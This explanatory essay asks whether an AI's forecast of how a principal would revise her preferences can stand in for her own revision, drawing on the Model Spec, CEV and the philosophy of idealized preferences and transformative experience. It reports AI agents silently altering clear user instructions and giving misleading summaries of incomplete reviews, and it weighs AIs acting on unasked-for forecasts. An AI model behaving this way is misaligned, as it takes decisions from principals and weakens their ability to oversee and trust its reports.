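# Can an AI's Prediction of How People Would Revise Their Preferences Replace Their Own Revision?

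## What it would mean for a prediction to stand in for a change of mind

People who delegate work often find out what they want only when they see the results. A client may reject a house plan that meets every point of the brief, and an editor who asked for a shorter article may want a missing passage back. Usually, the person sees a draft and reacts to it. An AI system that has a lot of information about the person could instead predict the reaction and change the draft before the person sees it. Whether such a prediction can replace the person's own change of mind is a question in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems act as people intend. Philosophers have long argued over a closely related question, whether what someone would want with better information counts for more than what they want now. Doctors face a similar question whenever they must work out what an unconscious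 patient would choose.

### The charity director

Suppose the director of a charity tells a team of AI agents to help as many people as possible with next year's budget. AI agents are systems, mostly running on large language models, that carry out tasks by taking actions such as searching, writing to people or moving money. Her agents return a list of forty grants. Most of the money goes to vaccination and clean water, and the list is good by the measure she gave them. But it leaves out a small rural clinic that the charity has funded for eleven years, because the clinic treats few patients for the money. When the director reads the list, the omission bothers her. She had said nothing about loyalty to old partners, and a week earlier she might not have called it a priority. Now she wants it to count for something, though she could not say how much.

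The director is the *principal*, the person or group on whose behalf an AI acts. Reading the list gives her *exposure*, which means that she sees or lives through the decisions and outcomes in question. The change in what she wants is an *actual revision* because it happens in her. A *predicted revision* is an AI's estimate of how her preferences would change after exposure or reflection. Her *idealized preferences* are what she would want with better information, more time or clearer thinking. If she reads the list an hour after a warm letter from the clinic, she may revise her preferences in a way she would reject on a calmer day. An AI could predict that revision correctly and still be wrong about her idealized preferences. Some proposals aim directly at idealized preferences. Under one of them, coherent extrapolated volition, an AI would act on what humanity would want if it knew more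 and thought longer.

One way the charity could arrive at its final list is for the agents to show the director their draft and wait for her response. This takes her time, and the draft gives her only limited exposure to the consequences, since seeing a line missing from a page is different from seeing a clinic close. Judging concrete outputs can also change people's standards, an effect known as criteria drift.

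Before drawing up any list, they could instead ask her to imagine one that drops some long-standing partners. This takes less work, and she still does any revising herself. But to ask that question, someone must already suspect that old partners might matter to her, which is most of what there is to discover.

The AI could instead study her letters and past decisions, predict that she would object, put the clinic back and send the money. If the prediction is right, the clinic gets its grant just as it would have if she had read the draft, and she has spent no time on it. But she has not noticed that loyalty matters to her or decided how much of the budget it is worth. If the prediction is wrong, she may never learn of the mistake.

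The AI could also follow a mixed procedure, using its forecast only to choose what to show her. The hard disagreements are about an AI that acts on the forecast without showing her anything.

### Why so little of the work reaches the principal

The practical case for prediction comes from scale, since nobody needs a forecast to get through forty grants. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of failures in delegation, points out that older automated systems worked within fixed sets of actions, whereas agents interpret vague instructions in ordinary language and so have more discretion in carrying them out. An agent told to "help as many people as possible" has this kind of discretion, and when it passes parts of the work to other agents, each of them exercises some of it. If ten agents each settle fifty questions a day, such as which applicants to shortlist, which reports to believe, and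 whom to contact, the director would need more than sixteen hours to review a single day's decisions at two minutes each.

The law has not yet adapted to this arrangement. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) raises the problem of what oversight can amount to when a chain of agents produces the output and no human sees each intermediate step. The volume of decisions makes oversight difficult, and according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), adding agents also makes the decisions harder to follow because the interactions behind them spread across the whole system.

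The director could rely on a summary from the agent at the top, but summaries can mislead. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes 1,200 controlled runs in which six models reviewed a body of files, half told to use subagents and half told to work alone. Delegation increased the share of the material the agents read, but when a review was incomplete, the account of it could still mislead.

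Sending more decisions up to the director does not necessarily help either. People who receive too many requests for approval may start to approve by reflex. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) links this danger to a "zone of indifference" in which people accept decisions without scrutiny. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) adds that they may misread the risk or rubber-stamp whatever an agent confidently recommends. If the director clicks through her four-hundredth item without reading it, she has authorised the grant but has had no real exposure to the case and no chance to revise her preferences. The alternative to a predicted revision is then often no revision, which is probably the best practical argument for prediction.

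Gwern (2025), in *Guardian Angels*, proposes language models personalised so closely that they emulate the user's values, in the hope of amplifying the user rather than replacing them. *Intelligent AI Delegation* raises the concern that a person at the end of a long chain may keep nominal authority over a decision but lose any moral connection to the result. An AI that acted on forecasts of the director's objections could have either effect, and much depends on whether she still sees enough to disagree.

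### Learning, discovering, forming and wavering

What the AI would have to predict depends on what happened to the director when she read the list.

Perhaps she learned a new fact, that the clinic would close without the grant and leave a district with no care. Her values have not changed, but her original aim of helping as many people as possible now gives her a reason to favour the clinic. An AI that knew this fact could predict her reaction, or could simply tell her the fact.

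She may instead have discovered a preference she already had. For eleven years she had renewed the clinic's grant without discussion, and the list made her notice why. Her own files contained evidence of the preference before the exposure, and an AI might well have found it sooner than she did.

Her earlier outlook may also not have settled how loyalty weighs against numbers, in which case she formed a new preference as she read. There may still have been a fact about how she would react, which a good enough model could forecast, but she had not yet given loyalty a weight for the AI to uncover.

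Finally, her reaction may have been noise. On another morning she would have read past the gap.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) criticises alignment methods that treat preferences as fixed, and names five ways in which preferences change. People adapt to what is available to them, as when someone stops wanting what they could never have. Their preferences also drift. They learn about the world and about themselves, which covers both the director's new fact and her discovered loyalty. They reflect on what they value. They also deliberately change what they want, for instance by practising an art form to appreciate it better.

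What an AI should try to predict depends on why a person's preferences change. When the change comes from learning, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow that an AI could aim at what the person would prefer if better informed. They think this might extend to reflection, if the AI could model how people with limited time and attention reason. The problem is harder when preferences change through drift, volition or adaptation to an oppressive or addictive environment. The later preferences are then no more informed or rational than the earlier ones, so even a perfect forecast would not settle which the AI should serve. Serving the current preferences would leave the AI free to shift them in undesirable ways, and averaging over a person's past, present and future selves requires weights that nobody knows how to set. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that matching preferences is too narrow a goal and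 that an assistant should meet standards for what a good assistant does.

Noise does not appear among the five, but the same paper sets out the usual model of it, Boltzmann rationality. A person chooses option *c* with a probability that rises with its expected utility:

P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

Here U(c) is the utility of the option, E[U(c)] is its expected value, and β measures how consistently the person picks what they prefer. At β = 0 the choice is random, and when β is large the person almost always takes the better option. Suppose the director compares two lists, one of which is worth one unit of utility more to her, with β = 1. She picks the better list about 73% of the time. If she chooses on Monday and again, independently, on Friday, her two choices will differ about 39% of the time, although her preferences have not changed. An observer who counted every reversal as a revision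 would therefore overcount revisions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard the model as too simple because people also err systematically, for example when the framing of a choice affects what they pick. The director might have missed the gap if the agents had sorted the list by country.

All of these histories can end with the director putting the clinic back. An AI that records only that act cannot tell them apart, yet they have different consequences for next year. If she learned a fact about one clinic, other old partners gain nothing from it. If she discovered a loyalty, it probably extends to all of them, and if the change was noise, it implies nothing about any of them.

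### Accuracy, authority and effects

Whether a prediction is accurate depends on what is being predicted and for when. An AI might foresee that the director will object but misjudge how much money she would move. It might also predict her preferences correctly for Tuesday but not for December, when results come in from the vaccination programme she cut to pay for the clinic. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes judging a course of events by the person's preferences at a chosen end point, and acknowledges that the verdict depends on which end point is chosen.

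*Does an accurate prediction carry the authority of the person's own decision?* Someone who cares only about where the money goes will see no difference between a clinic that the director restored and one that the AI restored in her name. Others will reply that a prediction is only evidence about a decision, just as an opinion poll is evidence about an election but doesn't elect anyone. Better data cannot settle this disagreement, because both sides can accept that the prediction is perfect.

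*What does relying on the prediction do to the person, and to later predictions?* People already rely on AI for a good deal of personal judgment. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 68,000 prompts from public records of chatbot use and found that, between 2023 and 2026, people increasingly treated language models as all-knowing authorities on subjective personal questions. The trend was similar in some 140,000 prompts that 52 participants donated from their own histories. Participants were often unaware that they used AI this way, and expressed dissatisfaction with it once they saw the analysis. These findings don't establish that the habit weakens people's capacity to revise their views, but they suggest that people may not notice when they have stopped using that capacity.

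The effect on later predictions is easier to see in the charity's files. Each time the AI restores an old partner unprompted, it adds another example of the charity standing by its partners to the files it uses for its next prediction. After a few years, much of the evidence about the director's loyalty would come from the AI's own actions.

### The Model Spec of October 2026

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave, bears directly on the director's case. On October 29, 2026, the company reorganised it around five values: models should be faithful to what people intend, keep harm low, be honest and open, support human agency and act with care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models taking more consequential actions need to use judgment in situations their instructions don't address, while remaining faithful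 to human intent and oversight. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises supporting human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

In the charity's case, these two values can conflict. Faithfulness to what the director cares about seems to favour restoring the clinic, while respect for her agency seems to favour leaving the matter to her. OpenAI addresses this conflict in a passage of its new Spec quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026). It says that a model which follows instructions only literally fails people in cases they did not anticipate, and that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants risks paternalism. OpenAI therefore wants the model to consider how the user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think more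 deliberately, and to raise these points where appropriate. Its example is an angry email that the sender might come to regret. But the model should not treat its forecast of what the user might eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made".

Under this policy, the agents may predict that the director will miss the clinic, and the prediction gives them a reason to tell her, but it doesn't permit them to restore the grant silently on her behalf. OpenAI's answer to the question of authority is therefore no, at least for its own models.

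The boundary is less clear in long tasks. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), which covers the previous version, OpenAI describes defaults as the model's "best guess" where nobody has specified a preference, and expects agents to fill in details autonomously while controlling side effects. Mowshowitz finds the hierarchy of instructions fundamentally unchanged in the new version, but complains that many of the added examples have overdetermined answers and so teach little about difficult cases. It seems difficult to say whether dropping an eleven-year partner is a detail or a decision, and an agent that settles fifty questions a day will face many such cases.

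OpenAI also says that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. *I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, 2026) gave 15 models from several developers 145 clear and lawful business instructions each and counted how often a model weakened or altered an instruction without flagging the change. Two Anthropic models did so most often, Claude Opus 5.5 in 42.8% of cases and Claude Fable 5.2 in 29.7%. The other 13 models averaged 5.8%, including OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol at 12.4%. When AlShikh challenged 65 of the Claude overrides, the model's reply acknowledged in about three quarters of them that it had substituted its own judgment. These are changes to what users had plainly asked for, so the figures do not measure how often models act on a forecast of what a user would later want. Unflagged changes matter in both situations, though, because a user who does not know about a change cannot object to it.

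## The philosophical case for acting on idealized preferences

OpenAI tells its models not to treat a forecast of what a user might decide as a decision the user has made. Many philosophers nonetheless give special authority to what people would want under better conditions than their present ones. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (2013), by crazy88 (a contributor to the web forum LessWrong) and a co-author, illustrates why. Someone wants to drink from a glass because they think it holds water, but it holds bleach. Handing over the glass would satisfy the desire and harm the person. If what is good for people depends on what they would want once they knew the facts, an AI that could predict those wants might serve them better than one that followed their instructions.

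### Why informed wants might count for more

*Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) gives two milder cases in which what someone wants differs from what would benefit them. A woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and that the marriage would fail. Someone else has no wish to try pineapple but would love the taste.

Sobel defends subjectivism about well-being, the view that things are good for people because people want them. On this view, a desire makes its object good for the person, rather than just being evidence that it is. The bleach example shows that not every desire can do this, so subjectivists have to say which ones can. The most influential answer is the full-information account, which picks out the desires a person would have if they knew all about their options, including what living with each would be like. Sobel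 traces the idea to John Stuart Mill, who looked to the preferences of people fully acquainted with both of the things they were comparing. Henry Sidgwick identified a person's good with what they would desire if they had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of what getting it would be like. In 1979, Richard Brandt proposed a version based on which desires would survive if the person repeatedly and vividly considered the relevant facts.

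In Sidgwick's account, a person receives a forecast of the outcome and then reacts to it. An AI that acts on a predicted revision has to forecast the reaction as well as the outcome. One can therefore accept Sidgwick's account of what is good for a person and still doubt that anyone else can work out what that is.

### The informed self as an adviser

Copying the wants of a person's fully informed self can give the actual person bad guidance. As crazy88 and the co-author point out, a person who wants to see a film should look up the showing times, but their fully informed self already knows the times and has no desire to look. Ideal-adviser theories avoid this problem by asking what the informed self would recommend to the uninformed one.

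Peter Railton developed such a theory in a 1986 essay, reprinted in *Facts, Values, and Norms* (Railton 2003). He begins with an actual person, A, and imagines A+, who has unlimited powers of thought and imagination and knows everything about A's body, mind, history and circumstances. Roughly, what is good for A is what A+ would want A to want if he were about to be in A's place.

Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. He is dehydrated but cannot tell this from how he feels, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus knows this, and also knows how distasteful Lonnie would find clear liquids and how much they would help, so he would want Lonnie to drink them.

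According to Railton, facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and situation make it true that clear liquids are in his interest. The wants of Lonnie-Plus, his imagined adviser, follow from those facts and do not create them. An AI could therefore reach the right answer without simulating Lonnie-Plus, just as a doctor could by noticing that Lonnie is dehydrated. An AI that modelled Lonnie's personality very well but missed the dehydration would bring him milk instead.

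Railton also describes how people discover their interests without an adviser. Lonnie drinks the milk and feels worse. Later he buys a bottle of 7-Up because the sign looks familiar, and he feels better. After several such trips he comes to want clear drinks when he is ill, perhaps without understanding why. Railton expects people to be better judges of their own interests than third parties, other things being equal. But he considers this kind of learning unreliable, and thinks that people quite often live out a normal life without recognising some of their most fundamental interests. On his account, a well-informed outsider could sometimes identify what is good for a person better than the person could by revising their own preferences.

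### Enoch's challenge and Sobel's reply

The philosopher David Enoch argued in 2005 that subjectivists, who hold that people's desires make things good for them, have no good reason to idealize those desires. He compares idealizing to improving a watch. Charging the battery makes sense because there is a correct time, which the watch may fail to show. If the correct time were simply whatever the watch read, the watch could not be wrong and nobody would have that reason to improve it. Likewise, if desires make things good, Enoch sees no reason to replace the desires people have with better-informed ones. He suspects that philosophers idealize to get answers they already think are right, which would mean that something other than desire settles what is good.

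Sobel replies that there is a fact to get right, which is what the option is like, not how valuable it is. His example is a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The taster might cleanse their palate between samples, come equally hungry to each one, and try the flavours in different orders. These precautions help the taster find out what each flavour is really like, and the testers can adopt them without a view about which flavour should win. Informing a desire serves the same purpose. If a desire depends on a mistake, the person wants the option as they falsely imagine it. The woman in Sobel's first case, for example, wants a marriage that she and her sweetheart could not have. An informed desire is therefore more truly a desire for its object.

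Enoch also argues that only people's actual desires connect them to their own good in the way subjectivists want. Sobel answers that travellers happily ask locals which restaurants are good, and that it would be strange to refuse the advice on the grounds that the desires it produced would feel alien.

Sobel's reply seems to rebut the charge of rigging the answers, but it doesn't justify every kind of idealization. It supports desires that a person would form on seeing an option accurately, but not desires that would result from flattery, tiredness or a clever advertisement, however easy those are to predict. Sobel adds that an idealization loses this justification to the extent that it cannot provide an accurate view. He had argued in 1994 that it sometimes cannot. For example, someone who had been through many first kisses could no longer experience another as a person who had never kissed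 anyone would. This difficulty is related to later work on transformative experience.

crazy88 and the co-author discuss two further objections from Sobel's 1994 article. A person's informed selves at different ages may give conflicting advice, and it is unclear which to follow. An informed self accustomed to a nearly perfect existence might also judge the actual person's life so limited that they would be better off dead. For the first problem, the essay proposes a simulated parliament, in which versions of the person from different times and possible histories vote and make trades. Its authors are less sure that this would solve the second.

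### Coherent extrapolated volition

Even with a theory of what is good for people, a machine still needs a way to find out what that is. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, start from what humanity would want under better conditions. crazy88 and the co-author note that this proposal only has to identify value accurately enough, whereas ideal-adviser theories define value and so must give a plausible answer in every case. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, also recommend theories of ideal preference as a promising basis for machine ethics.

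In the discussion under *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Yudkowsky explains how the procedure might work for one person. The AI observes the person and builds a model that predicts their decisions. An accurate model would predict that they will drink the bleach, so prediction is only the first step. The AI then has to separate what the person values from what they believe, replace those beliefs with its own better-informed ones, and run the model again. The model now predicts that the person would choose water. Yudkowsky expects separating values from beliefs to be difficult, since any accurate model of human decisions would be messy.

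Yudkowsky's 2004 essay introduces the idea with Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but his helper knows the diamond is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is for box A and his *volition* is for box B. The helper could advise him to ask for B, let him look inside, hand him B, burn box A, quietly move the diamond into A, or let him learn from his mistake. Most of these get Fred his diamond, but they differ greatly in how much he decides for himself. He changes his own mind if he looks inside the boxes, but goes on believing he guessed correctly if the helper moves the diamond.

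Fred lacks only a fact, but Yudkowsky wants the AI to extrapolate what people would wish if they knew more, thought faster, "were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up farther together. Thinking faster would help someone who plans to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks but would see a simpler way after another week's thought. Yudkowsky includes growing up together because the AI should model how people influence one another, since nobody would develop normally alone in a padded cell.

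It is harder to justify acting on what we would want if we were more the people we wished we were. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others. His real motive is hatred, though he believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes one day to hate nobody. Yudkowsky would have the AI predict what Fred would think if he had less hatred, and leave the murder out of his volition. Sobel's defence fits the diamond case well, but Fred may not be mistaken about what killing Steve would be like. The justification for overruling him has to be his own wish to be different, and the AI would have to judge how deep that wish goes.

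Yudkowsky offers three measures for judging when a prediction is too doubtful to act on, and calls them ad hoc. *Spread* is uncertainty in the result. The AI may be confident that someone will want a banana tomorrow, or may give it only a 30% chance. *Muddle* is conflict within the result, as when a person will not want the banana if it arrives but will complain if it doesn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. The person's actual decision has no distance. At short distance, they would readily agree once they heard the explanation. At medium distance, they would need long education and argument before the result seemed obvious, and at long distance they would find it incomprehensible.

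Where humanity's future course shows great spread, the AI should leave options open and wait for people to decide. If spread and muddle together become too great, it should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down. Yudkowsky also wants distance and spread to weaken a predicted "yes" faster than a predicted "no". Suppose there is an 80% chance that our remote future selves will prize cheesecake for reasons nobody today can understand. He thinks this gives the AI little reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes that exist. Later in the essay he questions building his rules on agreement and influence into the starting procedure, because they might make a flawed first design too hard to replace.

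Yudkowsky sets a stricter limit for people helping one another. A helper should not extrapolate a friend's wishes past the point where the friend would readily agree, because people extrapolate unreliably and are too inclined to interfere in others' lives for their own good. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept his answer. Yudkowsky thinks different precautions apply to a superintelligence. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement on a reference site, describes the proposal as far too difficult for a first attempt at smarter-than-human AI. An agent with today's imperfect understanding of its principal seems closer to the human helper than to a superintelligence.

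### Present values and control of the future

An AI that acted forever on what people want today would preserve their mistakes. Arbital's example is a team of ancient Greeks who build a superintelligence and tell it to pursue glorious deaths in battle. Changing the AI's values at random would be no better, since not every change is an improvement. The proposed solution is to specify what makes a change of view an improvement, such as learning new facts, considering more arguments or understanding oneself better, and have the AI work out where such changes would lead.

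Yudkowsky also intends the extrapolation only as a first step. Its main purpose is to find out what humanity would want in its place, and the AI might then replace itself with something very different, or shut down if people would not want it. He imagines it choosing a small set of background rules that people can understand, without managing the details of their lives, and eventually giving way to direct voting as their decisions come to match their volitions. He denies that its output would have any moral authority, and does not feel obliged to change his own opinions to agree with it.

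These safeguards depend on the same prediction they are supposed to check. If the AI misjudges what people would want, it may also misjudge whether they would want it to stop. Yudkowsky therefore considers appointing a Last Judge, someone tolerant and broad-minded who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. The judge might reject a good future because it looked strange. Yudkowsky imagines that America in 2000 would have horrified many Americans of 1800, and Arbital's Greeks might have vetoed any future without glorious deaths in combat. But if the Greeks had skipped this check, an error in their design could have destroyed them. The Last Judge would be a real person reacting to the outcome, but one who had not lived through the changes that led to it.

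### Continuing to ask

In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) would rather have the AI and humanity keep interacting than have the AI compute a "final" volition in advance. He argues that a prediction is a range of possible futures with different probabilities, and that there may be no single volition that holds across the whole range. He also thinks human history may have no final state, so a theory of safe AI should not rely on one.

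Yudkowsky had largely anticipated the point about probabilities with his idea of spread. The point about final states is weaker against a procedure that may replace itself, although he too foresees a moment when the programmers start the AI and cannot undo it. The stronger reason for Hibbard's approach is that people's later reactions could keep correcting the AI, whereas a volition computed once depends on what the AI knew at the time. But an AI can interact with people without asking them to decide. Hibbard's own AI would learn from whether people are happy or unhappy, and a person can be happy with a result that they would reject on reflection.

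*Criticisms of CEV (request for links)*, a LessWrong discussion from about 2010, contains a blunter objection. One commenter argues that if an AI needs to know what humanity wants in a thousand years, "it should just wait for 1000 years and then ask". The answer would then come from the people concerned, who would know far more than anyone does now. Another participant suggests that the AI might conquer death even if people said this was not a high priority, because better-informed people would disagree. The first commenter would strongly prefer the AI to ask "Why not conquer death?" before ignoring what people had told it.

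The objection is strongest where nothing has to happen soon. An AI doesn't need to know today what music people will want in the next century. But a participant in the discussion replies that the wiser person whose judgment the AI is waiting for may wish it had started preventing death right away. The AI will also be unable to ask the people who died while it waited. When an outcome can't be undone, deciding well whether to wait requires some prediction of what people will later think of the delay.

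The answer people reached after a thousand years might not be a good one either. Arbital points out that the AI's actions would influence what people came to think. If the AI did nothing, people might damage their minds while trying to modify their brains. They would then have revised their views themselves, but not through anything like learning or reflection.

This reply does not justify acting on every confident forecast, because actions can be irreversible too. It most strongly supports actions that keep a choice open. If an AI saves someone's life, that person can still decide later what they think about death. The charity director's agents could set aside some money for the clinic while she considers the list, which protects the grant without deciding for her.

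Another participant raises a deeper problem for prediction. An AI needs some idea of wisdom before it can predict what a wiser person would say, because one adviser would send someone to LessWrong to make them wiser and another would send them to church. Yudkowsky's 2004 answer to a similar question is to extrapolate what the person would be like if they knew more and thought faster, ask that extrapolated person what wisdom is, and then extrapolate again using their answer. This starting point is less controversial than a ready-made definition of wisdom, but each round moves further from the person whose wishes the AI is supposed to serve.

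### A standard of correctness

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) distinguishes the problem of deciding what an AI should aim at from the problem of finding out what people actually want and what an action will lead to. It treats changes in the target over time as a further problem. The case for idealized preferences mainly addresses the choice of target. If it succeeds, it supplies a standard by which both predictions and a person's present requests can be right or wrong. By that standard, an AI that brings Lonnie milk has failed to help him, even if he asked for it and thanks the AI afterwards.

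Others doubt that preferences are the right target for AI. Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* that human preferences, even at their most coherent, often drive societies toward dysfunction. They prefer goals that developers can check against something other than people's approval, such as factual accuracy, which forecasting scores can measure. Yet they defend these goals as what people aspire to when they reflect on the AI they would want to encounter, which comes close to an appeal to idealized preferences. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) stress in *Positive Alignment* that what makes a good life may vary with culture, individual development and situation. They want users to authorise a system to help align their immediate actions with their higher-order goals. The AI's authority would then come from the user's consent, which the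 user could give or refuse however accurate the AI's predictions were.

Even if idealized preferences are the right standard, AIs may be unable to meet it. Yudkowsky expects whole populations to be easier to predict than individuals. An AI might be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of humanity would agree with some proposition, without knowing what a particular person would say. That prediction might be enough for emergency measures on behalf of humanity, but it is little help to an agent working for one charity director.

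A prediction at short distance can be tested directly. Fred can look in the box, and someone who hears the AI's explanation can say whether they agree. At medium distance, the test might take years of education, and different ways of teaching the person might lead to different answers. At long distance, the person could not understand the question. An AI might use long-distance predictions to correct people's deepest mistakes, but nobody yet knows how to check those predictions.

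## The philosophical case that revision must be the person's own

Defenders of idealized preferences assume that there is a fact about what a person would want under better conditions, which an AI's prediction can get right or wrong. Some philosophers doubt that there is always such a fact. Others accept the prediction but deny that it entitles an AI to act, or worry about what happens to people when nobody needs to wait for their views.

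### Many possible selves

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith was drawn to the view that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealized version of that person would value, but he came to doubt that it could provide an authoritative standard. He compares human beings with Clippy, an imaginary robot whose only goal is to make paperclips. Clippy's goal is written in one place in its software, so programmers could make the robot smarter and better informed without changing the goal. In humans, beliefs, desires and habits of thought are tangled together, and idealization is supposed to turn them into coherent values. Nobody can require idealization to preserve a person's values, because on this view those values are whatever idealization produces.

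Someone therefore has to choose the procedure. Suppose an altruist learns that reading a certain novel would turn them into an egoist. The novel contains no falsehoods and no obvious errors of logic. The altruist can fully accept this forecast and still wonder whether the book would teach them something or corrupt them. After reading it, they would say it had taught them something, but they would say so even if it had corrupted them.

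The difficulty remains even if we ask what the altruist would want with full information. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with machines computing something that this version cannot explain to him. The present Carlsmith would rather have a world of happy puppies, and he cannot tell whether the larger mind has found something precious or gone badly wrong.

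People could choose the procedure they now favour, but they may be torn about that as well, or favour one that would mislead them. If the right procedure is the one they would favour after being idealized, the definition is circular, like defining the best voting system as the one that the best voting system would choose. A bad procedure could also pass this test, since someone brainwashed into loving paperclips might approve of the brainwashing.

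Carlsmith's second problem is indeterminacy. People's values depend on whom they meet and what they read first, and this may remain true of their idealized selves. One version of the charity director might visit the rural clinic before studying the figures on vaccination, and another might visit afterwards. Both would have the same information, but they might weigh loyalty differently. An AI could predict both results correctly, but its predictions would not determine which one to follow.

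The third problem Carlsmith raises is passivity. Suppose a person should do whatever they would do with full information, and they now have it. When they ask what to do, the answer is whatever they would do in their current situation. No further prediction will help, and they have to choose. Carlsmith concludes that people partly create their values through such choices, so there may be no earlier fact about those values for anyone to predict. A friend told him he was distressed that his own idealized self might turn out like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. Carlsmith answers that the friend is free to reject that self, however reliably reflection would produce it.

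The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* summarises Ruth Chang's more precise account of how choosing might create a reason. Chang thinks that a person whose existing reasons do not settle what to do can create a further reason for one option by committing to it. If the director's reasons do not settle whether to favour loyalty or numbers, her commitment to the clinic may be part of what makes loyalty count. An AI might foresee that commitment, but if it acts before she commits, the reason does not yet exist. Chang's view is controversial, and Carlsmith admits that he has no worked-out explanation of why such choices are not arbitrary.

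A defender of prediction can reply that a person's possible selves may agree on a great deal. Hardly any plausible version of a person wants to torture cats or spend their fortune on eating bricks. Vagueness need not matter either, since some people are bald even though nobody can say exactly how few hairs make a person bald. Carlsmith accepts much of this. An AI could forecast the results of many different ways of reflecting and rely on what those results had in common. That would cover factual mistakes, such as a dehydrated traveller's craving for milk, and probably most serious harms.

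But this kind of agreement is least likely on the question the director most needs answered, which is how much money an old partnership is worth. Her reaction may still be predictable, but Carlsmith's argument shows that several accurate predictions may be available, and that choosing between them may be part of deciding what she values. He treats his imagined selves as advisers he can consult and overrule, and the director could treat an AI's forecasts the same way.

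### Experiences that change the judge

Paul (2019), in *Précis of "Transformative Experience"*, introduces the argument of her 2014 book with a story in which Dracula offers you one chance to become a vampire. Your friends who have accepted are delighted, and tell you that you cannot understand the life until you live it. Becoming a vampire would be *epistemically transformative*, because it would teach you what the life is like, which no description could do. It would also be *personally transformative*, because it would change your core preferences. A transformative experience, in Paul's strict sense, is both. Her main real-life example is having a first child.

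Such experiences cause trouble for the standard account of rational choice. As Villiger (2024), in *Transformative Experience*, sets it out, a person considers the possible outcomes of each option, judges how good and how likely each one is, and adds up the results:

EV(option) = Σ P(outcome) · V(outcome)

Here P is the probability of an outcome, V is its value to the person, and EV is the expected value of the option. Paul argues that in many personal decisions, V depends heavily on what the outcome would be like to experience. People judge this by imagining themselves in the outcome, which they cannot do for a kind of experience they have never had. A prospective parent may know all the probabilities and still be unable to estimate V.

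An AI with records from a million parents might seem to supply the missing number for how good it would be to become a parent. The philosophers Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa describe a mystery box. Nobody can say what looking into it is like, but everyone enjoys it, so it seems reasonable to look. Harman (2015) likewise argues in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony* that a woman could rationally decide whether to become a mother by relying on what others tell her about the value of the experience. Harman also considers the objection that parents are unreliable witnesses because they are thinking of how glad they are that their own children exist.

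The records may also describe people who differ from the person deciding. In an example from the philosopher Sarah Moss, half of those who go through childbirth call it miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who plans to decline one, or who hasn't made up her mind, can't just apply the 50% figure to herself. Better data would help an AI with this problem, but the data might always leave out the trait that makes a particular person different. This limit applies to prediction in general, not only to predictions about transformative experience.

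Some evidence also suggests that people's own forecasts are more accurate than Paul's argument implies. Villiger reports a 2022 meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli, which found people no worse at predicting their feelings about transformative outcomes than about familiar ones, though they could be poor at both.

Paul replies that good information would not be enough. According to Villiger, she holds that even a person who miraculously knew how much they would value an outcome, without having imagined it, could not choose it authentically. Paul writes that experts and friends can inform prospective parents but shouldn't decide for them, because the parents will be responsible for the decision and will have to raise the child. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) extends the point to AI. A model can rank the paths open to someone, but the person still enters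 a future whose value may look different once they are living it. A confident score may hide this by making the future seem more settled than it is.

Authenticity may not require imagining the outcome. People sensibly take up careers and move to countries they can barely picture. If the question is how good an experience is likely to be for someone, an AI with enough data seems to avoid most of Paul's problem.

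It does not escape the change in preferences. *Choosing for Changing Selves I* asks whether a person facing such a choice should go by the values they hold when they decide or by those they will hold when they feel the effects. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes combining the values of past, present and future selves and giving each a weight. In a simplified version with two selves, the value of an option is

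V = w · V(now) + (1 − w) · V(later)

where w is the weight on present values. Suppose someone rates life with a child at 4 out of 10 and life without one at 6. An AI correctly predicts that as a parent they would rate their life at 9, and that without a child they would still rate it at 6. The childless life then scores 6 whatever the weights. Life with a child scores 6.5 if the two selves count equally, but only 5 if present values get 80% of the weight. Data about other parents might improve the 9, but cannot say what w should be.

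According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul also objects that Pettigrew's method treats a person's future selves like other people whose interests have to be balanced, and that it assumes a score of 9 from the later self means the same as a 9 from the present one.

Some people reject their future selves' values in advance. Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian socialist who will inherit a fortune and expects that he may then lose his ideals. He asks his wife to regard him as having ceased to exist if that happens. If an AI accurately predicted that he would become a contented landowner, he would take the prediction as a warning.

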